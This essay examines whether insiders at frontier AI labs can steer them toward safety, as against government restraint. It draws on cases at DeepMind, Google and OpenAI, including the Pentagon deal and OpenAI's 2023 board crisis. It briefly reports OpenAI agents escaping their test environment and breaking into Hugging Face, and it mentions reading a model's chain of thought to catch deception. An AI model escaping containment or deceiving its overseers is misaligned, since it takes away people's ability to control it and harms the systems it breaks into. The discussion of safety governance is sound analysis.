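# Individual influence inside frontier AI labs and the case for government restraint

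## The dispute and the assumptions behind each side

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. Leaders at all three say in public that the technology could do catastrophic harm, and some of their researchers took the job because they believe it. People disagree about whether joining a lab is a sensible way to act on that belief. One side holds that it is better for a careful person to have the job than a careless one. The other side holds that competition determines what a lab does, whoever works there, so only governments, which have the power to compel, can restrain frontier development.

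The fear of unsafe AI predates DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three competing labs that each set out to be the safe one. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, described this pattern to Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Hassabis met his co-founder Shane Legg at a lecture on AI safety, and they started DeepMind in 2010. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman first discussed founding OpenAI in 2015, they talked about being more responsible than DeepMind. OpenAI staff who thought the company was not safe enough later split off to form Anthropic.

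Some critics suspect that the warnings are marketing. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

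The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including people losing control of AI systems; and systemic effects on jobs and human autonomy. The lab leaders list much the same risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei names loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months freely downloadable models could carry grave biological and nuclear threats beyond any government's control (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

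The starkest statements are about loss of control. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for solving alignment in superintelligent systems. Nobody knows how to measure such a probability, so the figure is best read as an expression of how worried a well-placed person is.

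People who think this way give several reasons for building the technology anyway. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he argues that abstaining would deprive humanity of the benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes a manifesto in which Hassabis describes his lifelong conviction that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with all the cognitive powers of the human brain) would be among the most beneficial inventions ever if people built it responsibly. When a philosopher asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, why he carried on, he said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Arguments about influence matter for someone who builds AI because they believe their own presence makes the result safer, but they have little bearing on someone who builds it for the cures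 or the thrill.

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei gave two reasons for calling on the industry to slow down. One was this incident, and the other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

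### The seat at the table

The phrase comes from Hassabis himself. After years of trying and failing to get an independent safety board inside Google, he told Mallaby that by being part of the team, and understanding the pressures on a corporation, he would have a seat at the table and could speak up for safety when it counted. Mallaby, recounting this to Jack Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, called it "a sort of flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world". The reasoning deserves a fairer hearing than that, because thoughtful people at every level of the labs rely on it. In its full form it has five premises:

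1. The insider learns things that outsiders cannot.
2. The insider can change decisions.
3. The insider does better than whoever would otherwise hold the job.
4. The insider's judgement survives pay, loyalty and status.
5. Better conduct at one lab changes the overall outcome.

The premise about knowledge is the easiest to grant. Staff see models before release and know how training is going, and Axios describes them as the people with the clearest view of how fast AI is advancing. The premise would be weaker if outside investigators regularly learned the important facts as early as employees did, or if employees learned of important decisions only after their managers had made them. It would also matter less if people could get the same view without working for a lab. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators with access like an employee's, from organisations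 such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. If that works, a worried researcher could get that view by joining an evaluator instead.

It is harder to show that insiders change decisions. In a convincing case, the company would have had a commercial reason to go ahead, an insider would have objected on safety grounds, and the company would have changed course. Repeated cases where insiders objected and lost would count against the premise, and Alexander's history of OpenAI contains some. In his telling, Amodei, while still an employee there, led a pro-safety faction against a pro-business one around the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman usually won. This is one writer's reconstruction of an internal conflict, but Amodei was the kind of informed and determined insider the argument depends on. But private influence leaves few traces. In 2023 Hassabis suggested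 to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that he hold international talks on AI safety, and Mallaby learned of it only from Sunak's advisers. The thin public record therefore doesn't show that insiders achieve much, and it is only weak evidence that they achieve nothing.

Another question is who would do the job, and how, if a given person refused it. Mallaby defends Hassabis on the grounds that if he quit to become a professor, the race would go on and the world would be no safer. But this reasoning can also weaken the case for staying, because if the race would go on in much the same way without Hassabis, his presence isn't changing it much. Staying is justified only if his likely successor would be worse in a way that changes what the lab does. Evidence against this justification would be safety posts that labs readily refill with people just as worried, departures that leave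 a lab's conduct unchanged, or recruits whose talent speeds up model development more than their caution improves the models.

Whether people inside the labs keep their judgement depends partly on money. The political commentator Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Amodei, calls for a slowdown. In a companion note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Mallaby thinks something similar happened to Altman, who may have sincerely wanted to be slowed down until his desire to win overwhelmed that wish. Alexander responds with examples of people who put their convictions ahead of their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, at a possible cost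 of $2 million. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions of dollars in equity.

These cases prove that pay does not corrupt everyone, but both men showed this by leaving, so they no longer have a say inside their labs. Among those who stay, it is hard to tell someone who has changed their mind for good technical reasons from someone who has rationalized the change. A telling test would be whether staff become more relaxed about risk as their shares gain value, while equally expert outsiders with the same information do not. Even that would test only beliefs, and people's conduct can change when their beliefs do not. Hassabis still says he is worried, but by Mallaby's account he runs a lab that is racing as fast as it can. It also releases open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them, although Hassabis's own analysis implies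 that they are dangerous.

The premise about the overall outcome matters most, since a catastrophe caused by one lab would also harm the customers of another. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", in which a lab shows that careful practice is compatible with commercial success and its rivals copy it. In a sequel to his September essay, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always take an interest in that practice.

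Safety practices show some sign of spreading. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, though this is poor evidence that any of them delayed a model. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set an example, which pushes others to race as well, and that this is a bad trade if Anthropic's own best practice falls well short of what safety requires. The premise would fail if rivals copied only the easiest practices, or if they responded to each careful lab's new model by hurrying their own.

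### The case for government restraint

The opposing argument needs only three premises: a lab that holds back alone falls behind its competitors, rival labs cannot enforce promises to one another, and only a state can compel all of them to hold back.

Competition works through race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or spend less on safety because its rivals may do so. Hassabis, himself inside the race, conceded this when he told Axios, in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Evidence against the premise would be labs that held something back, accepted a real delay, and lost no ground. Anthropic is an odd case because it advertises its caution and, as Karpf says, is currently winning. Perhaps caution is less of a competitive disadvantage than the argument assumes, or perhaps Anthropic has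 not yet taken many of the precautions that would set it back. Its market position alone can't settle which, so one has to examine its individual decisions.

The labs could agree to slow down together, but only through voluntary commitments that no outside body can enforce. Bengio and colleagues find that most AI risk management is still voluntary. Each lab might prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to observe it. Competition law is another obstacle. The New Indian Express, in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, notes that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that companies may agree on limits. Amodei also accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

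Embedded evaluators would help detect a breach, but enforcement also requires penalties. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on the banks. The premise would weaken if the labs kept a burdensome mutual promise for years with only reputation to enforce it.

The remaining option is binding restraint by the state, meaning limits on training or releasing models that it can enforce by orders, fines or other penalties. Axios reports that in June 2026 an American export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules. This crude example shows that a government can stop a lab. But Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions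 to a wise tree that takes a day to say hello because they are so slow, and a government may not act wisely or in time.

A state also has less power to compel labs outside its borders. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejects a pause because China would not join one, and Hassabis said in 2025 that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them. These are serious objections to relying on governments, but they don't show that anyone else could force labs to comply. The nearest candidate is a body like FINRA, the private, industry-funded watchdog for Wall Street, but a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. A private body that could make every lab comply without such backing would be a counterexample to the claim that only governments can compel them.

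### Holding both views

A person can accept all three premises and still take a job at a lab, because insiders can lobby for laws. Hassabis did so in July 2026, when he proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA and answerable to the US government. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models, and neither man seems to think his own good intentions are enough.

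The insider then no longer has to show that rivals will copy good behaviour. The premise about the overall outcome can also be true because a respected lab leader helps to bring about a law that binds everyone. The relevant evidence is then what the lab asks legislators for, including what its lobbyists ask for in private, and there is reason for suspicion. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, says that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Goldsmith doubts that Altman meant it when he asked Congress for regulation. Mallaby is more charitable about the early years. He reports that a White House official who worked on AI policy under President Biden met no resistance from the labs to the idea of rules, though he adds that those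 rules did not constrain the labs very much.

An insider who lobbies for legislation still helps build the models in the meantime, so the worries about replaceability and judgement remain. The two arguments directly conflict only when someone cites the insider's influence as a reason not to legislate.

### Idealists and realists

The words "idealist" and "realist" cause confusion in this debate. Mallaby's account could be summarized as Hassabis going from idealist to realist. He first sought formal oversight of AI and ended up trusting his own influence within Google. Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain, reviewing the book for The Wire, use "idealism" for the boards, panels and summits that failed, after which Hassabis would just try to be present when decisions were made. A critic of relying on influence from inside a company would swap the labels, since trusting one decent person to prevail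 over a corporation's incentives sounds idealistic. Goldsmith uses "idealistic" in another sense, to describe Hassabis's hopeful view of what the technology is for.

In his conversation with Goldsmith, Mallaby speaks of a contradiction that one could even call hypocrisy, but he uses neither label for the change. He compares Hassabis to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and wrongly thought he could influence its use. He told Mounk that the lesson of DeepMind's failed experiments was that governments have to intervene, and he does not present personal influence as the hard-headed answer.

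Idealism here means confidence that well-meaning people, and the safeguards they design, can steer a lab. Realism means the view that incentives and power determine what a lab does. By these definitions, Hassabis was an idealist when he sought an oversight board within Google, and still was when he settled for a say in decisions. His July 2026 proposal, which includes mandatory tests, is realist.

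## DeepMind inside Google: the search for independent oversight

Hassabis spent years seeking firmer safeguards before he settled for personal influence. He and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted a ban on military use, a safety board and, later, a separate legal structure for DeepMind. Google agreed to the ban and the board when it bought the company, but it refused to give up control.

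### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Google bought DeepMind, a small London research company, in 2014, for $650 million according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The founders had more bargaining power before the sale than they ever had afterwards. Facebook was also interested in buying DeepMind, and most of the company's value lay in its researchers, who could have left. The founders could therefore ask for conditions as well as a good price, and Google accepted a ban on military use and agreed to set up a board to oversee the safety and ethics of the technology.

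The wording of the ban comes from Hassabis's later description. Alex Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes him as saying the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes." Read literally, this would rule out using DeepMind's software to sort satellite photographs or plan supply routes, as well as to aim weapons.

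But once the sale closed, Google owned the company it had made the promise to, so DeepMind could hardly sue to enforce it. A founder who thought Google had broken the promise could complain or resign, but resigning would have left Google with the technology.

### The safety board

The board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, the rocket company of Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale. It reached no agreement. In Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, says Musk came away thinking that the board was worthless and that Google's people had no intention of limiting what their AI could do. Musk wasn't a neutral witness, since by December he had helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

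A board like this was always going to struggle. Google executives took part, so they would have been overseeing themselves, and Musk was about to back a competitor that could have benefited from inside knowledge of DeepMind's progress. An oversight board needs people who understand what the lab is doing and gain nothing from its success or failure, and few people in AI fitted that description in 2015.

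### Project Mario

From 2016 to 2019, DeepMind's leaders campaigned for an independent oversight board under the name Project Mario. Google could ignore or dissolve a committee it had appointed, so this time the leaders tried to change who controlled DeepMind. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes the plan as spinning DeepMind out of Google under a semi-independent board.

Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had explored a legal structure used by nonprofit organisations, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. In English law the usual form is a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails, and they hold no stake they could sell. The directors answer to those members and are bound by the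 purposes in the company's constitution. If DeepMind had taken this form, Google could still have paid for the research and licensed the results, but it could not have used a shareholder's vote to replace the directors.

Google could refuse because it owned DeepMind outright, and nothing could change without its consent. Agreeing would have meant giving up control of a company it had bought and was still funding. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of about £470 million for 2018, and the next year's accounts show that its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders could threaten to leave, but they would have had to leave behind their code and the Google computers they used to train their systems. They would also have had to find another investor willing to cover losses on that scale and accept the oversight that Google had just turned down.

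Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said no. According to Olson, Hassabis didn't formally tell DeepMind's staff until April 2021 that the talks with Google were over and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. The founders had roughly the same arrangement in 2015, except that the earlier one included outsiders.

The structure might not have worked even if Google had agreed to it. A legally independent board could have refused a contract or held back a model, but DeepMind would still have needed hundreds of millions of pounds a year from Google, which could have given it less at the next round of funding. The structure would still have had an advantage, because such pressure takes time and leaves evidence, and the directors would have had a legal duty to something other than Google's profits.

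### Hassabis's argument for trust

Hassabis has since explained why he stopped looking for a structure. In a passage that Turner quotes from Mallaby's biography, he says he first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, through rules that didn't depend on anyone's good faith. Later he decided to focus on building real trust with the people who ran Google and to rely on having a say in decisions. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he also expects that a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch."

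This argument has some merit. Outside directors meet a few times a year and get nearly all their information from managers. Someone who works with the engineers every day can spot a problem while it is still easy to fix. A chief executive is also more likely to listen to a colleague who has delivered results for ten years than to an ethicist he is contractually required to consult.

Turner replies that an individual with informal influence faces the same pressure as a board, but with worse incentives. That person owns shares, likes their colleagues and has built a self-image around the company. Outsiders can't see what they argued for, or whether they argued at all. Turner also notes that Hassabis arrived at this philosophy only after Pichai had turned down the formal version. That doesn't make the philosophy wrong, but losing the fight over formal powers gave Hassabis some reason to favor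 it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* mentions more than thirty hours of conversation between Mallaby and Hassabis, whom Mallaby portrays as a remarkable human being. Mallaby still thought this arrangement gave the world flimsy reassurance. His point is about how much anyone else can rely on it, and Hassabis's sincerity doesn't help much with that.

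### What DeepMind's leaders did influence

Hassabis had much influence over what DeepMind researched. The best example is AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Mint, when a colleague, John Jumper, mentioned that the system could predict millions of structures in a month, Hassabis said they should just do it, and DeepMind later released more than 200 million structures free to scientists. A more commercial manager might have sold access. But the decision harmed no Google product and brought the company a Nobel Prize, so we can learn little from it about what happens when safety costs money.

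Chatbots are a better test. In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, DeepMind published a paper on a chatbot called Sparrow. DeepMind had trained Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as not giving medical advice and not pretending to be human, and to support factual answers with evidence from the web. When testers tried to trick it, it broke the rules about 8% of the time. DeepMind did not release the chatbot. In January 2023, Hassabis told *Time* that DeepMind might run a limited trial later that year, and he advised the industry against moving fast and breaking things.

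That caution ended when a competitor's chatbot became popular. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. In April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, whose main job was now to build the Gemini models to compete with OpenAI's. Sparrow never became a product. It's hard to say how much of the earlier restraint was Hassabis's doing, because Google had its own reasons to worry about a chatbot that made things up under the name of a search engine people trusted.

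Limits on military work lasted longer. In 2018 Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract and the company dropped it. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance that violates international norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. Turner credits the list for Google's decision that year to abandon a bid for a $10 billion contract. Also in 2018, DeepMind, its co-founders and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

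By 2024 some DeepMind staff thought Google was drifting away from its earlier commitments. That May, about 200 of them, roughly 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* (2024). In February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Whatever Hassabis had said in private, he took part in this decision and co-wrote the post that announced it.

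### Google's agreement with the Pentagon

In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Turner explains that this phrase restricts little. Legislators wrote American surveillance law before AI could sift through huge amounts of data about people, so a lot of mass profiling is legal. In his view, building an autonomous weapon is legal too. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Turner set out to stop Google from accepting the terms.

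Most of what follows comes from his own account. He is arguing a case and admits to anger, but he is specific about dates and documents and includes details that favor Google. Outside reporting confirms the outcome.

Turner had begun in January by trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to American immigration agencies, after federal agents shot and killed two people. He didn't think petitions or strikes would work. He reasoned that Google would not miss a hundred ordinary engineers, but that AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. So he focused on Dean, who was one of Google's first employees, co-led the Gemini project and had spoken out against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business. None of them replied.

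When the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis in late February, Turner called on Google to stand with Anthropic in a post on an internal channel. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He contacted them, and within a day or two about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March he persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner says he was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind.

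Turner quotes a *New York Times* report of 18 March in which a former official said that the brief had added to the Pentagon's worries about relying on Google, which had backed out in 2018 and might do so again. So an employee with no formal power had made the customer hesitate, though he had not changed what his own employer wanted to do.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. The terms would have banned targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, while allowing uses such as missile defence. Google's chief scientist would appoint the review body, and the cloud business would get two of its seven seats. The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but an annual report to all the company's AI employees would disclose any overrulings. Anyone who wanted to dissolve the body would have to give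 notice and disclose its unresolved findings. Turner wanted to make it embarrassing to break a commitment, which was a much smaller request than Project Mario had been.

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body. Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal straight to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed keen but told him he would not hear back for months. He wrote to the senior staff again and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They didn't reply.

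Google signed the agreement in late April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google signed hours after more than 600 employees publicly asked Pichai to refuse, and that the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI on secret military networks. TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass* confirms the "any lawful purpose" terms. Turner says that the contract's language about what the models "should not" do isn't binding, and that its restrictions are weaker than those in OpenAI's agreement. He learned of the signing from a group chat at a quarter to midnight. He left on 9 June without another job, saying he couldn't do any more work after the signing.

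### Google's answer, and how much the case proves

Google's side of the argument comes mostly from Turner's account of what managers told him. Before the signing, senior managers assured him that the leadership shared his concerns and would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo correctly predicting that the leadership would accept one. Afterwards, a common reassurance was that the Pentagon would get only API access, meaning that it could send requests to the model but would not hold a copy of it. With an ordinary customer, Google could check those requests for misuse. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers inside a military network that has no connection to Google's own, in which case it can't check any of them. His guess is plausible, because it would be odd for the Pentagon to send classified requests to a company's ordinary data centre.

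Hassabis's defence was more general. He told employees that the company's principles, which require a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms, had not changed, and that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. The argument about democracies is serious, but it supports working with the Pentagon, which Turner's proposal would also have allowed. It doesn't explain why Google had to give up any binding say over how its technology is used. Google also can't weigh benefits against harms for uses it never learns about.

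Turner himself reports that Google withdrew from bidding on a military drone contract after an ethics review, so its internal process can stop some projects. The process seems to work when a contract is clearly for a weapon, but a general agreement to supply a model for any lawful purpose gives reviewers no such warning.

Turner thinks this settles how much people can influence a lab from the inside. He argues that this was perhaps the clearest red line the Gemini project would ever face, and that the people who had pledged not to cross it didn't obtain a single binding provision. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* treats the story as a cautionary tale, because Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen.

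Google's lawyers could argue that the 2014 condition doesn't cover Gemini, because the merged lab built it and it isn't simply technology "coming out of DeepMind". But if a merger is enough to dissolve the promise, the promise offered little protection. Another objection is that military contracts are a different matter from the catastrophic accidents that worry Hassabis most, and that he might have saved his influence for preventing those. Turner answers that the two overlap. One of the main ways to catch a model that deceives its users is to read its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers, and an isolated military network won't by default have trained people doing that.

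Turner's inference about Dean is weaker than his case against the contract. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least some binding terms. But Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms Turner proposed, and that xAI, Musk's AI company, would have supplied its models anyway. If Dean had threatened to resign, Google might have let him go and signed the contract. In that case, even the company's most valuable employee couldn't have stopped the deal, which would weaken the seat-at-the-table argument more than Dean's lack of nerve would.

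No one can rule out that Hassabis prevented something worse. Turner acknowledges this, but says the terms were already close to the worst he had imagined. That makes it unlikely that Hassabis prevented much worse terms in this negotiation, though he may have had successes in others.

### Hassabis gives up the daily running of the lab

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over the Gemini models and reports to Pichai.

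The memos by Pichai and Hassabis that the company published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* only partly support the reading that Hassabis was leaving management to work on AI governance, though he had proposed an American standards body for AI only weeks earlier. Hassabis wrote that he believes AGI is close, that it is critical to get the next steps right, and that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture and help influence what is to come". He mentioned strategic and global AGI matters but did not name regulation or governance. He also wrote at length about Isomorphic and curing diseases. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending a lot of time on outside engagements and that the two had long discussed a role in shaping the future of AGI.

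The memos don't mention the commercial background. A new version of Gemini that Google had planned for June was still unreleased, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) notes that Google's shares fell 4% on the news. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) puts the change in the context of model delays and a string of prominent departures. Hassabis's own account of his reasons is therefore not the only plausible one, though none of this shows that Pichai pushed him out.

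Dean left the same day to start a public benefit corporation in which Google is an investor. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with his 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon agreement.

Hassabis's remarks since then fit a mixture of motives. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the profile that Mint republished, that helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely was the most important thing he could do over the next few years. The same profile describes him as turning more of his attention to science. In October he said that the world would eventually need an international regulatory framework, with a certification process that could adapt quickly as the technology changes, according to The News International's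 *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). But The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The two positions are compatible, although a government that would rather not regulate could quote the second to justify doing nothing.

He had defended his place inside Google by saying he would be there when a safety decision came up. The memos now describe his role in Gemini as advising the people who run it.

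## OpenAI: a board with the power to dismiss, and safety staff without it

OpenAI began with the kind of independent board that Hassabis and his co-founders could not get from Google. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when they later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft put billions of dollars into the subsidiary but had no direct say in its governance, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* explains. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They had the power to dismiss the chief executive and used it in November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later.

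### Altman's dismissal and return

Four of the six directors removed Altman on 17 November. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Their public statement gave almost no detail beyond the charge that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* later collected reporters' findings. Altman had allegedly led one director to believe, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and Sutskever had reportedly listed 20 occasions when he thought Altman had misled executives. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had also given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that she and her colleagues learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the directors who could dismiss Altman had trouble finding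 out what he was doing.

The board also needed people to run the company without Altman. Microsoft offered a job to Altman and then to anyone who wanted to follow him. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, so the staff could have carried on much the same work there. DeepMind's founders had no such option when Google turned them down. About 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, including Sutskever, who had changed sides. Investors pressed for the same thing. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. When Altman returned, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

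People often cite this as proof that formal oversight fails when enough money is at stake. I think that's mostly right, but the directors also helped their opponents by asking hundreds of employees to accept the loss of a popular leader without telling them what he had done. A board that had published its evidence and lined up a credible successor might have kept more of the staff.

It's also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal. In its March 2024 summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and said it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, which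 makes the finding less reassuring. The crisis shows how hard it was for the board to remove a chief executive, but nobody knows whether the same board could have made him cancel a dangerous model.

The staff had more power that week than the board, and they used it to bring back the chief executive. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the employees most worried about safety, appear not to have signed the letter, though Leike called on the board to resign.

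### What the 2025 restructuring left of the board's authority

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so the power the board used in 2023 still exists.

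The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to challenge the change in court in return for certain conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own release standards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

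The power to stop a single release is more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive. The directors of 2023 had to either put up with Altman or start a fight over who ran the company. The committee can object to one model without removing anyone. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to a large extent they oversee themselves. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, which gives investors more reason to resist a costly delay. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he would not say whether it had ever done so.

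### Superalignment and the departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Alignment researchers need computing power because they test their ideas by training and running models, and they compete for chips with the teams that make products.

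OpenAI's promise described a fixed amount of computing power, though many people remember it as 20% of everything the company had. The team's share would therefore have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips, even if the company had kept its word in full, which it apparently didn't. People familiar with the team told *Fortune* in May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never came close to getting the promised 20%. OpenAI published no schedule for meeting the promise, and the team could only complain about a shortfall to the executives who had caused it.

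Leike and Sutskever announced their resignations on 14 May 2024. A few days later, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do safety research, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's reporting. He left because his team was struggling to get the computing power for it.

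Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had quit in April for a different reason. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly "around the time of AGI". His doubt bears directly on the seat-at-the-table argument because it concerned the company's most important decisions. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had fired over alleged leaks.

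OpenAI closed the Superalignment team that same week and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. A reasonable argument for this is that safety researchers who work next to the people building a model will notice more than a separate department would. The drawback is that nobody then has a dedicated budget for long-term risk, so nobody can do what Leike did and publicly accuse the company of withholding it.

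OpenAI now divides safety work among several groups, including alignment researchers and a safety systems team led by Saachi Jain. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. Safety staff therefore supply evidence and advice but have no veto.

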